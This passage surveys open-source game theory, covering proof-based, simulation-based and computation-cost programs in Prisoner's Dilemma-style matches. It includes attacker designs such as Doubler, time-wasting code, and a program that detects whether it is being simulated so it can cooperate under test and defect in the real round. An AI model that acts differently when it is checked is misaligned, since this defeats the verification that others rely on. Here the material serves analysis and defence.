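DUPOC could therefore begin by writing out a record of its opponent's run. If the record ends in cooperation, it is the proof DUPOC needs. If it ends in defection, DUPOC can stop searching, because a sound system cannot also prove that the opponent cooperates. The work is polynomial in the number of steps the opponent takes to choose its move. Against an unconditional defector, this cuts the search from 3,200 years to almost no time. Simulation gets the same answer with even less computation, because it runs the program without turning the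 run into a proof.

A proof that a program finishes can be shorter than the record of its run. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) discusses a function whose values are so large that writing out the computation would take an extremely long proof. Peano Arithmetic can still prove that the computation for input n finishes, using a proof whose length is polynomial in n. This difference rarely matters in a match, because a program that needed so many steps would never make its move.

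Claims about many possible inputs are harder to prove. In a single round, DUPOC needs to know only how its opponent responds to one input, DUPOC's own code. A buyer who checks a seller's program may want a proof that it delivers on every possible order. If an order is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possible orders, and a dishonest seller could choose one on which the program keeps the money without delivering.

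A short proof may exist if the program handles all orders alike. But complexity theorists generally expect that in every proof system, some true claims of this kind have no proof of polynomial length. This is the conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, and Pudlák studies a family of conjectures that go beyond it.

An opponent can also strain the budget by having long code. In the system that Duclaux and colleagues use, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, and the statement has to identify the opponent. If the opponent's code is much longer than k characters and has no shorter description, no proof about it will fit within the budget.

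Critch deals with this by letting the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. He needs this even for honest programs with different budgets, because each program's code contains its own budget as a number, which may be too long for the other program to write down. But his theorem requires the extra budget to grow faster than in proportion to the code's length, so an opponent could make a failed search arbitrarily long by padding its code with meaningless comments. Once the code is long enough, each character of padding adds on average more than one character to the budget, and each character added to the budget multiplies the time of an exhaustive search by 100. A fixed budget prevents this, but it also makes DUPOC defect against very long honest programs.

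DUPOC gives cooperative opponents a reason to keep their code simple. A cooperator that DUPOC can verify gets 2, while one whose code is too complex to verify gets −1. Critch and colleagues call this rewarding legible cooperation. DUPOC also cooperates with programs that reward legible cooperation in others. Critch and colleagues leave open the conditions under which a population containing DUPOCs would evolve until every program rewarded legible cooperation.

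The incentive does not apply to an opponent that will defect anyway. Such an opponent gets 0 from DUPOC whether its code is simple or tangled, so it loses nothing by making the check take as much computation as possible.

### Proving that a search has failed

Self-reference creates the remaining hard cases, in which the opponent also chooses its move by searching for a proof. If the search succeeds, another program can check the proof it finds. If the search fails, the opponent takes its default action, and to predict this, a checker has to prove that no proof exists within the opponent's budget.

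Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof of this failure can be longer than any proof the failed search would have considered. They use a program that does the opposite of whatever it proves about itself, here called AntiBot:

```
def AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If AntiBot, playing against a copy of itself, found a proof that it defects, it would have to defect, because the proof system is sound. But its code makes it cooperate whenever it finds such a proof, so the search must fail, and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer. So a failed search does not always have a certificate, within the same budget, of the default action that follows. A program with a larger budget might still find a proof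 of the statement.

CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DUPOC(k) is a different program, so against it the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates, whatever the budget.

DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove within k characters that CupodTrollBot cooperates. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because a search with the same budget k has failed. If a proof of that failure fits within DUPOC's budget, both programs cooperate and get 2. If it doesn't fit, DUPOC defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. Nobody knows which happens for large k.

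The answer depends on an open problem about the consistency of arithmetic. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction". For each n, the system can prove Con(n), if only by checking every string of at most n characters, but it is not known how short the proof can be.

Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the proof needs at least n^ε characters, for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák later showed that a polynomial number of characters is enough. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives both bounds for Peano Arithmetic itself. For one type of proof system, researchers have raised the lower bound to a multiple of n/(log n)², which is slightly less than n.

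If DUPOC could find its proof about CupodTrollBot, the system could prove Con(n), for an n just below k, in little more than k characters. The known bounds neither rule this out nor show that it is possible.

A checker that uses a weaker system than its opponent may be in a worse position. Pudlák considers it very plausible that a sufficiently weaker system has no polynomial-length proofs that the stronger one is free of short contradictions. If he is right, any such proof rules out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* points out. He expects his claim to be extremely difficult to prove, because proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP.

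CupodTrollBot could avoid this difficulty by comparing the opponent's code with CUPOD's character by character. The comparison would give the same answer as the proof search, and a record of it would be a short proof for DUPOC to find. A cooperative program meant to get DUPOC to cooperate should therefore use a direct test wherever one is available, so that its own cooperation does not depend on a failed search.

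PrudentBot, a program by LaVictoire and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The second condition lets PrudentBot defect against programs that cooperate with everyone, but it also makes the difficulty harder to avoid. DUPOC defects against an unconditional defector only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that the search fails.

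With unlimited computing, PrudentBot can do so in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It then cooperates with DUPOC's unlimited counterpart and with its own copies. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a fixed budget and found that its behaviour depends on the same open problem. If the certificates don't fit within k, PrudentBot defects against DUPOC and its own copy, and each side gets 0 instead of 2. Its author would then have given up cooperation with similar programs to gain 1 point against unconditional cooperators.

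Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve other programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and CupodTrollBot, which form 78 pairings if each program is also paired with a copy of itself. They proved the outcome of 69 pairings for large budgets. For the other nine, they proved what happens if the necessary certificates fit within the budget and what happens if they don't, but whether they fit remains undecided.

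## Programs that simulate each other

A program can avoid proof search by running its opponent and copying the result. The simplest version, here called CopyBot, needs only one instruction:

```
def CopyBot(opponent):
    return opponent(CopyBot)
```

CopyBot needs only one simulation to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator or defect against an unconditional defector. Against another CopyBot, it never reaches a decision. The first copy simulates the second, which simulates the first again, and so on. Each call must wait for the next one to return a move, so the programs continue until they run out of time or memory.

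Oesterheld told Filan that the same idea would work if the authors submitted their programs one after the other. Once one author has submitted CopyBot, the other does best to submit a program that cooperates, because CopyBot will copy whatever that program does. The endless chain arises when both authors submit CopyBot.

### A small chance of cooperating outright

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the chain with a random choice. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise does the same as CopyBot:

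```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if random() < ε:
        return C
    return opponent(FairBot)
```

Here random() returns a number between 0 and 1. The program's full name is ε-grounded FairBot. Below, "FairBot" means this program, not DUPOC, which once had the same name.

When two FairBots meet, every call has a probability ε of ending the chain. The call that ends it returns C, the call above it copies that C, and so on up to the real round. They therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, with simulations in place of earlier rounds.

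To find the average length of the chain, let E be the expected number of calls, including the first. The first call always happens. With probability 1 − ε, it leads to another call, which starts a chain with the same expected length:

E = 1 + (1 − ε)E, so E = 1/ε

With ε = 0.1, a FairBot needs ten calls on average to choose its move. The chance of needing more than n calls is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1% at n = 44.

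A larger ε shortens the chain of calls but makes FairBot easier to exploit. Against an unconditional defector, FairBot gets −1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so it loses ε per match on average. Halving ε halves this loss but doubles the average number of calls when FairBot plays another FairBot.

There is also an upper limit on ε. If an opponent cooperates with probability p, FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Under the payoffs used here, the opponent's average payoff is 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p. This rises with p if ε is less than 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. Oesterheld (2022) gives the same limit in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. He also points out that the chain ends even if only one of the two programs has an ε above zero, so FairBot can cooperate with CopyBot.

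Filan thought the repeated simulations were wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. He suggested that a compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, could check whether the opponent is another FairBot and, if so, skip the simulations, since a chain of FairBots can only return C. If the compiler doesn't recognise the opponent, FairBot still has to run the opponent's code.

Oesterheld used Löb's theorem to prove that FairBot and DUPOC also cooperate with each other. His proof uses an idealised DUPOC with no limit on proof length. A program that simulates its opponent has to repeat the opponent's computation, so in a real match FairBot would have to carry out DUPOC's whole proof search nine times out of ten before it could move.

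### An opponent that doubles the calls

An attacker can exploit this with a program that runs FairBot twice each time it runs:

```
def Doubler(opponent):
    opponent(Doubler)
    opponent(Doubler)
    return D
```

Doubler calls FairBot twice only to use up time, and ignores the results. Each FairBot call ends at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise runs Doubler, which makes two more FairBot calls. One call therefore leads to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 new ones on average. The expected number of new calls is about 357 after ten levels of nesting and about 127,000 after 20.

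Sometimes the calls happen to end early, before they have multiplied. Let q be the probability that a FairBot call against Doubler ever finishes. It finishes at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it finishes only if both of the new FairBot calls finish, which has probability q²:

q = 0.1 + 0.9q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/9. The probability that the calls finish is 0.1 with no further levels, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109 within one level and about 0.1107 within two. These values keep rising but never pass 1/9, because putting any number below 1/9 into the right-hand side of the equation gives another number below 1/9. FairBot therefore has a one in nine chance of finishing, and otherwise runs forever.

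*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* applies the same equation to a case with no attacker. In a three-player game, a FairBot might simulate both of the others to see whether they cooperate. If all three players submit this program, each call again leads to 1.8 new ones on average, and the programs usually never finish. The paper shows that there is a risk of never finishing whenever each call leads to more than one new call on average.

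### Why a slow attacker also slows itself

Doubler runs the same code to choose its own move in the real round. It calls FairBot twice and finishes only if both calls finish, which happens with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. Doubler is therefore one-ninth as likely to finish as FairBot, the program it is attacking.

If the rules count a program that never finishes as defecting, Doubler defects every time, and FairBot cooperates only if its first random number is below 0.1. Doubler then averages 0.3, the same as a plain defector that does no computing, whereas a cooperator would have got 2. If the rules penalise programs that fail to answer, Doubler does even worse.

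The same argument applies to simpler ways of wasting time. If an opponent runs a calculation that takes t seconds and then defects, it spends t seconds in its own round. FairBot runs it with probability 0.9 and so spends 0.9t seconds on average, slightly less than the attacker. A program that is slow to simulate is usually slow to run, so an attacker needs one that takes longer to simulate than to run.

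An attacker may be able to exploit the overhead of simulation. Code often runs more slowly inside a simulation because the simulating program has to isolate and monitor it. If a simulation takes five times as long as a normal run, an attacker that normally runs in three seconds takes 15 seconds to simulate. Under a ten-second limit, the attacker answers in time, but its opponent runs out of time before the simulation finishes.

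A deadline can have a similar effect even when simulation adds no overhead. Hawkbot would have met the 2013 tournament's time limit, but an opponent that simulated it would have had only a thousandth of a second left for everything else.

An attacker would benefit most from being able to tell a simulation from the real round, because its program could then loop forever in simulations and answer at once in the real round. FairBot makes this difficult because it simulates its opponent playing against FairBot itself, so the opponent receives the same input in both cases. The attacker would have to look for other signs, such as the time or the number of unfinished calls.

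If a checker tests its opponent against some other program, the opponent can easily tell the test from the real round. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a post from August 2026, describes a checker that, like Mennen's sample program, simulates its opponent playing against CooperateBot, and an opponent that defeats this checker. The opponent first runs its partner with no input. In the test, the partner is CooperateBot, which ignores its input and returns C, so the opponent copies that C and passes. In the real round, the partner is the checker, which crashes without a program to simulate, and the opponent defects.

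The argument about slow attackers also depends on the attacker needing to make a move, and the dishonest seller in the opening example might not need to. If the seller only wants to tie up the buyer's computer, it can send code with an endless loop and never run that code itself.

### Making all the simulations stop together

Programs can have good reasons to run more than one simulation. In games with several players, they may need to predict what every other player will do. Even with two players, some strategies depend on more than the opponent's last move. Grim trigger, for example, defects forever after its opponent defects once.

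A program can keep the calls from multiplying by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that this sustains cooperation in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma if ε is at most 1/3. It works there because a player who defects hurts everyone else, including whoever defected first. In other games, a punishment hurts only one player, so it has to target the right one. If the simulated opponent defects, the program can't tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing someone else.

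Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore designed a new program that can simulate every player. It does not draw random numbers as it goes. It receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input, and uses the list as follows:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, it chooses its move without simulating anyone.
3. Otherwise, it simulates all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list. It removes the first number for one set of simulations, the first two for another, and so on until it has removed T numbers.
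4. It treats the results as a record of T earlier rounds of a repeated game, and chooses its next move from that record.

A simulated program with a shorter list has fewer numbers left before the one that makes it stop. Every simulation at a given stage stops at the same number, so the nesting cannot go deeper than T. These programs provably finish with probability 1 when they play one another, even if they use different values of ε, as long as each ε is above zero.

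The guarantee still holds if one player submits a different kind of program that meets several conditions. The most important are that the program must make only a finite number of direct simulations, finish whenever its simulations finish, and remove at most a fixed number of entries from the random list before passing it on. A version of Doubler that passes on the list it receives meets these conditions. It can still run its opponent twice, but both runs finish.

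An attacker could break the conditions by simulating the new program with a made-up list, such as 0.5 repeated forever. With ε = 0.1, the simulated program looks for a number below 0.1 and never finds one. Any program that simulates the attacker's program then waits forever, but the attacker's program also waits forever in its own round.

The programs finish with probability 1, but they can take a very long time. Each stage simulates all the earlier stages again, and each of those simulations does the same. For two programs that use the same ε, these rules imply a total of 3ᵀ calls, including the first. With ε = 0.1, T is 20 or more about 12% of the time, and at T = 20 a program would make about 3.5 billion calls. Each extra number in the list triples the number of calls, but the probability of reaching that length falls by only 10%. The average running time is therefore infinite, and the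 paper proves that this happens whenever at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2.

Nearly all of these calls are duplicates. Each stage has only as many different simulations as there are players, so two programs with T = 20 have at most 40 different simulations to run. A program can store the result of each simulation and reuse it, a technique called memoization. When ε = 0.1, this reduces the average number of simulations for two players from infinity to 18. More generally, memoization provably makes the expected running time polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value that any player uses, provided that choosing a move from the record also takes polynomial time.

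Memoization works because the random numbers are an input. In Oesterheld's original program, two calls to FairBot draw different random numbers and may return different results, so the result of one call cannot be reused for the other. If both calls receive the same list of random numbers, they must return the same result. But the polynomial bound covers only matches in which everyone submits the new type of program. An attacker could make up a different list for every call, which would make the stored results useless.

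### What shared randomness adds

Each real program can pass its own private random list to everything it simulates, instead of sharing one list with the other real programs. The simulations still stop together, and the results on halting and running time are essentially the same. A shared list lets the players' programs sustain more kinds of agreement. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs with a shared list can achieve every set of payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives each player more than its guaranteed minimum.

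The paper illustrates the difference with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A single defector takes 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can stop a defector by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but a pirate who hires one alone can't enforce anything.

With a shared list, the other two pirates' programs see the same simulated defection and can hire the lawyer together. With private lists, one may see a defection that the other misses. The first pirate can exploit this by defecting three times out of four, using its own random numbers to decide when. It then averages at least 10.66, more than the 10 from cooperating, no matter how the other two respond to the defections they detect. The paper proves that without shared randomness, no programs that rely only on simulation can make the equal split an equilibrium.

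Players can obtain a shared list from a central source or create one themselves. In the authors' sketch, each player puts a string of random digits in its program, and the programs combine all the strings into a single seed. As long as one string is truly random, no other player can control the result. But a finite seed sets a maximum value of T, and a program at this maximum can't be in a simulation, so it could safely defect. The authors hope that with long enough seeds, exploiting this would take too many resources.

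An earlier design, from DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023), extended Oesterheld's program to more than two players by using a shared random device instead of having programs pass lists to one another. The device detects how deeply a simulation is nested and signals to all simulations at the same depth whether to stop.

All these methods require the players to agree on more than the original FairBot does. Oesterheld told Filan that this was a drawback of the new design. If players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still finish, but it becomes harder to predict what those programs will do.

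### BudgetBot and the partner that judged it correctly

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid nested simulation. Its main program, here called Inspector, checks whether its opponent is "nice", meaning that the opponent cooperates with any program it predicts will cooperate with it. Inspector edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing each call that would simulate Inspector with the answer C. It then analyses the edited code and cooperates only if that code can no longer defect. FairBot passes because its edited code returns C whatever random number it draws.

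The post then describes BudgetBot, which is CopyBot with a one-second time limit:

```
def BudgetBot(opponent):
    try:
        with timeout(1):
            return opponent(BudgetBot)
    except Timeout:
        return D
```

BudgetBot simulates its opponent and cooperates if the simulation returns C (cooperate) within a second. When Inspector replaces the simulation with C, the remaining code is too fast for the timer to run out, so the modified program always cooperates. Inspector correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates.

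In the real round, BudgetBot has to simulate Inspector, including all the editing and analysis. If this takes more than a second, BudgetBot times out and defects. Inspector then gets −1 and BudgetBot gets 3, although neither program's author was trying to exploit anyone. Inspector correctly predicts how BudgetBot responds when its simulation shows a partner cooperating, but BudgetBot runs out of time before its simulation shows Inspector cooperating.

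The post treats this as an accident, but a selfish author could produce it on purpose. A version of BudgetBot with a limit of one millisecond would pass the same inspection and defect against almost any partner that needed time to compute its move. Inspector could partly protect itself by timing its own analysis. If the analysis had taken more than a second, Inspector could defect too, because BudgetBot would time out. Both would then get 0, so this prevents the exploitation but doesn't restore cooperation, which would require Inspector to finish its analysis in under a second.

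*A failed solution to open-source game theory* says that BudgetBot would time out just as readily against FairBot, but that depends on how long each call takes. With ε = 0.1, a chain of about ten simple calls would normally finish in far less than a second. If each FairBot call took a tenth of a second, perhaps because the program consulted a language model, the chain would exceed the limit about 35% of the time.

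Two copies of BudgetBot always fail to cooperate. Each runs the other, which starts a new timer and runs the first again. The outermost timer started first, so it runs out first, and the real program defects. Both copies get 0, even though Inspector would classify each as nice. Adding FairBot's random choice would solve this, because the chain of simulations would then usually end long before the timer ran out.

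### A shared allowance of steps

A reader of the post suggested giving each program a fixed number of computing steps, which the reader called "gas". A program has to give part of its allowance to any program it simulates, and the simulated program can pass on part of what it receives. However many simulations the programs start, together they can't use more steps than the original allowance. If FairBot has 10,000 steps, Doubler can waste at most 10,000.

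Counting steps also makes waits like Quinn's harmless. If the system counts a step in a simulation the same as a step in the real round, the overhead of simulation no longer matters either.

The allowance creates a new problem if programs can see how many steps they have left. A program can then tell whether it is in the real round or a simulation by checking whether it started with the full 10,000 steps. An attacker could use this to cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real round. Against FairBot with ε = 0.1, it would get 3 every time, while a program that always defects averages 0.3. Hiding the number is difficult because a program has to know roughly how many steps it has before it can give some of them away.

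An attacker that finishes just before its deadline keeps its advantage even if every program has the same step limit. If the limit is 10,000 steps, a program can use 9,999 and still make its move. An opponent would need a higher limit to simulate that program to the end, because it also needs steps to start the simulation and read the result.

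## Games in which each player pays for its own computing time

Some theorists set no limit on how many steps a program may run, but each step lowers its author's payoff.

Kovařík and colleagues also charge for checking, but in their example Alice knows the charge before she decides to check. When the charge depends on running time, the other player can raise it by making its code slower to check.

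### Taking a safe payment instead of an answer

Halpern and Pass (2014) begin *Algorithmic Rationality* with a one-player game. The player receives a random n-bit odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong answer costs $1,000, and declining earns $1.

Ordinary game theory treats computing as free, so it recommends working out the answer however long the number is. If computing costs money, working out the answer is worthwhile only when it costs less than $1, the difference between the payment for a correct answer and the safe payment. The cost rises with n, so when the number is long enough, the player should take the safe payment of $1 instead.

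Guessing rarely beats the safe payment of $1. A guess that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which exceeds $1 only if p is above 99.9%. Halpern and Pass work through a case with 100-bit numbers in which any computation longer than two units of time costs $2. Every primality test takes longer than that, so testing the number earns 2 − 2 = 0. About 3% of odd numbers of this size are prime, so a player who always says "composite" loses about $27 on average, and the safe payment is the best choice.

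The example doesn't quite work at real computing prices. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, and beyond roughly 2,900 bits, guessing "composite" without testing pays more on average than the safe $1. Below that length, an ordinary computer can test the number in well under a second. Taking the safe payment is the better choice only if computing is expensive, as Halpern and Pass assume, or if the question is much harder than primality.

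Halpern and Pass's general framework covers games with any number of players. Each player chooses a program, and a complexity function assigns that program and its input a number, which can represent running time, memory use or code length. A player's payoff may depend on everyone's actions and everyone's complexity, so the framework can describe a player who is content as long as its program runs faster than its rival's. It can therefore also describe an attacker who gains by slowing others down. Halpern and Pass also use the framework to explain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by reducing a player's payoff when its program uses memory.

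Deducting the computation players use from their payoffs can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the deduction is one unit larger for a random choice than for a fixed one. A player who randomises could avoid the extra deduction by switching to the fixed move that does best against the opponent, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them would gain by changing to the move that beats the other's. Halpern and Pass (2010) state in *Game Theory with Costly Computation* that an equilibrium always exists in finite games of this kind if there is no extra deduction for randomising and the payoffs are computable.

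The basic framework assumes that players already know how much computing time each program needs. An exhaustion attack usually depends on the victim not knowing this in advance. Halpern and Pass can represent this by letting the running time depend on a fact that the player cannot see. In a match between programs, that fact might be whether the opponent's code contains a trap.

### Payoffs that shrink with every step

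Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, studies games between programs that read each other's code and, unlike Tennenholtz's programs, may loop forever. He discounts each player's payoff for computing time by multiplying it by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1 and t is the number of steps that player's own program takes. Economists discount future income in the same way, because people prefer a dollar today to a dollar next year.

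The rules for programs that fail to answer are:

- A program that never halts gets zero.
- If its opponent does halt, the opponent gets the highest payoff its chosen action could have earned, multiplied by its own δ^t.

Fortnow requires payoffs of zero or more. With negative payoffs, a player could reduce a loss by stalling. His version of the Prisoner's Dilemma adds 1 to each payoff in the earlier table:

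| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Adding 1 to every payoff changes this game, though it would not change an ordinary one, because the discount cannot reduce a payoff of zero. With the earlier payoffs, each player got 0 from mutual defection, so a slow opponent could not lower that payoff.

For the technology of 2008, Fortnow suggested a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². At that value, a billion steps cost almost nothing and ten trillion cost nearly everything:

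| Steps taken | Share of the payoff left |
|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 99.9% |
| 10¹¹ | 90.5% |
| 10¹² | 36.8% |
| 10¹³ | 0.005% |

In these games, the payoffs determine how long a check is worth running. Suppose a program can defect at once for 1 point, or check its opponent for t steps and then cooperate for 3 points. The check is worthwhile if 3δ^t > 1, which holds for t up to about 1.1 trillion.

Fortnow makes a similar point about a chess game in which a win is worth 100 points, a draw 50 and a loss 1. Perfect play would require such a long search that the discounted payoff would be lower than the 1 point for resigning immediately. A sensible player searches a few moves ahead and accepts an imperfect answer.

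### Programs that punish by simulating

Fortnow's main result, like Tennenholtz's, is a folk theorem. In a folk theorem, almost any division of the payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least a certain minimum. Fortnow's minimum is the best a player can do if its opponent sees its action first and then chooses the most damaging response.

The theorem covers any joint plan of play that meets this condition, including plans in which the players randomize their actions jointly. For any margin of error, there is a δ below 1 at which some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff within that margin of their payoff under the plan. The margin is necessary partly because the programs take a few steps to run.

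The equilibrium programs work as follows:

1. Each author draws a random string of bits and writes it into the program.
2. Each program checks whether the opponent's code is the agreed code, apart from the random string.
3. If it is, the program combines the two strings and uses the result to pick a pair of actions from the plan. It then plays its own half of the pair. As long as one string is truly random, the other author cannot bias the result.
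4. If the code is different, the program simulates the opponent. If the simulation returns an action, the program chooses the response that gives the opponent the least.

Simulation makes the punishment harsher, because the punishing program can compute the opponent's action before choosing its own. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. An opponent who cannot see a player's coin can hold that player to an average of 0.5, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows only an even split. Seeing the coin first lets the opponent hold the player to 0, so Fortnow's programs can sustain a split in which one player wins 90% of the time.

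The same method works in a game where each player names a whole number and the higher number wins $100, with an even split for a tie. This game has no ordinary equilibrium, because a player can always name a higher number. Fortnow's programs both output 1 and split the money. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program simulates it and outputs its number plus one.

Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, study this game with programs that cannot read each other's code. In every equilibrium of the type they consider, both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that discounting leaves them with almost nothing. When programs can read each other's code, conditional cooperation saves computing time, because each program can verify that the other will not start a race to produce the larger number.

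The folk theorem excludes games in which a player can never get more than its minimum. Such a player gains nothing from cooperating, so it would rather answer at once than spend even a few steps comparing code.

### What a slow opponent costs the punisher

A program that simulates its opponent has to wait for the result, and every step reduces its payoff. The table gives the payoffs in Fortnow's Prisoner's Dilemma, punisher's first, when the plan is mutual cooperation and δ is 1 − 10⁻¹². The figures ignore short running times and any overhead from simulation. The last column shows a program that, like CliqueBot, defects as soon as it finds different code.

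| Opponent's program | Punisher simulates first | Punisher defects at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed code | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Defects at once | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Defects after 10¹² steps | 0.37, 0.37 | 1, 0.37 |
| Never halts | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

An opponent that runs for a trillion steps cuts both payoffs to about 37% of what they would have been, and one that never halts leaves both players with nothing. Fortnow wrote his rules so that a player would not suffer because "the other player's program used a large or infinite amount of time". The rules protect CliqueBot, which gets 4 against a program that never halts, but they don't protect a program that simulates its opponent, because the simulating program then never answers either.

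In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a punisher gains nothing by simulating its opponent, because defecting is the harshest response to either move. In matching pennies, the right punishment depends on the opponent's move, so a program that skips the simulation has to guess.

Simulation overhead makes the punisher's position worse. If simulation multiplies the number of steps by five, an opponent that defects after half a trillion steps keeps 61% of its 1 point and the punisher keeps 8%. Fortnow and Santhanam avoid ordinary simulation in one of their proofs because the overhead would reduce the payoff too much. Instead, they build the other program's behaviour directly into the machine, which saves time but can require an enormous machine.

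The pair of programs is still an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreed code earns its author 3, while departing from it earns at most 1, or 0 if the new program never halts. The punisher's losses after a deviation do not affect whether the pair is an equilibrium.

This does not protect against an opponent willing to lose points to do harm. If an opponent submits an endless loop, it and the punisher each lose 3 points. The loop is worth submitting if the opponent values each point of damage at more than a point of its own, or if a rival of the punisher gives it more than 3 points for the attack. Against CliqueBot, the most damaging response is to defect, which makes CliqueBot lose 2 points instead of 3.

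Fortnow's formula also limits how much a player can lose by computing, because multiplying by δ^t can reduce a payoff to zero but never below it. Halpern and Pass subtract the cost of computing in their examples, so a long calculation can leave a player worse off than if it had never played. This is closer to what someone who rents computers by the hour faces.

Fortnow and Santhanam both discount a player's payoff only for that player's own computing time, because a player who has finished can use the remaining time for something else. This is reasonable if answering early frees the player. But if a buyer's money stays locked up until the seller's program responds, the seller's delay also harms the buyer, even if the buyer simulates nothing. Fortnow says his results also hold if the discount depends on both running times.

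### The factoring game

In Fortnow and Santhanam's main example, asking a question takes less computing time than answering it. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Otherwise, Alice wins. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai had introduced the game earlier as a puzzle. In ordinary game theory, Bob always wins because he can try every possible divisor, but in practice one would expect Alice to win by sending a long number.

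To solve the puzzle, Fortnow and Santhanam discount each player's payoff at a separate rate. Alice loses a fraction a of her payoff with every computing step she takes, and Bob loses a fraction b of his. They assume b = a^c for some constant c, usually greater than 1, so that Bob can take more steps than Alice for the same loss.

Alice can afford roughly 1/a steps before the discount becomes serious, so she can write a number of about n = 1/a bits. Bob can afford roughly 1/b steps, which equals n^c. The winner therefore depends on whether Bob can factor n-bit numbers in about n^c steps:

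- **Bob wins** if, however Alice generates her numbers, some algorithm factors almost all of them in substantially fewer than n^c steps. When c is greater than 1, every equilibrium then gives Alice 1 and Bob 2.
- **Alice can win** if she has a way to generate numbers, in time proportional to their length, that is hard enough. Any algorithm that takes only slightly more than n^c steps must fail on all but a vanishing share of long numbers. There is then an equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1.

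Factoring therefore has to be hard on average for the numbers Alice sends. A few very hard numbers would not help her if she could not find them quickly.

These payoffs are limits as both rates approach zero, so that computing time reduces payoffs less and less. Fortnow and Santhanam use what they call a uniform equilibrium, in which the players keep the same programs as the rates fall and neither can gain in the limit by switching to another fixed program.

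In Alice's winning equilibrium, she sends a random number that is (1/a)/log(1/a) bits long, and Bob gives up immediately. Suppose a is 10⁻⁶ and b is 10⁻¹². With base-2 logarithms, her number is about 50,000 bits long, and if writing each bit takes one step, she loses about 5% of her payoff. As in the primality game, Bob gets 1 for giving up and 2 for the answer. Even if he were certain to succeed, factoring would be worthwhile only if it took him fewer than about 700 billion steps.

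Recent factoring records suggest how far out of reach that is. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two prime factors of an 896-bit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's AI model Claude in September 2026. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or nearly a billion seconds on one graphics processor. If a computer takes one second to make such a number by multiplying two primes, factoring it takes about 950 million times as much computing time.

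But that ratio measures how much computing time an answer would take, and Bob does not try to find one, so Alice's question takes up hardly any of his time. It would use up his computing time only if he misjudged its difficulty or were obliged to answer.

In another equilibrium, Alice loses even though factoring is hard. Bob submits a program that factors whatever it receives, however long that takes. Alice then cannot get a payoff above 1, so she may as well send the number 2, and Bob wins with little computation. Like Fortnow's punisher, Bob relies on a threat that would ruin his own payoff if he carried it out. But Alice moves first, and if she sends a hard number anyway, Bob does better by giving up. Fortnow and Santhanam therefore expect her to choose the equilibrium that favours her.

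Bob could also prepare his answers in advance. If he knew a and could design a program for that value, he could store the factors of every number Alice might send and look them up quickly, and Alice would always lose. But a table of all million-bit numbers would need about 2^1,000,000 entries, so this works only when there are few possible questions.

Alice benefits from a hard question because the rules reward her when Bob fails. A seller who wants a cautious buyer to cooperate would instead want the check to be easy, since the buyer will refuse if it fails. In the factoring game, the seller would send the factors along with the number. Bob could then multiply them and test that each is prime, which takes far less work than finding them.

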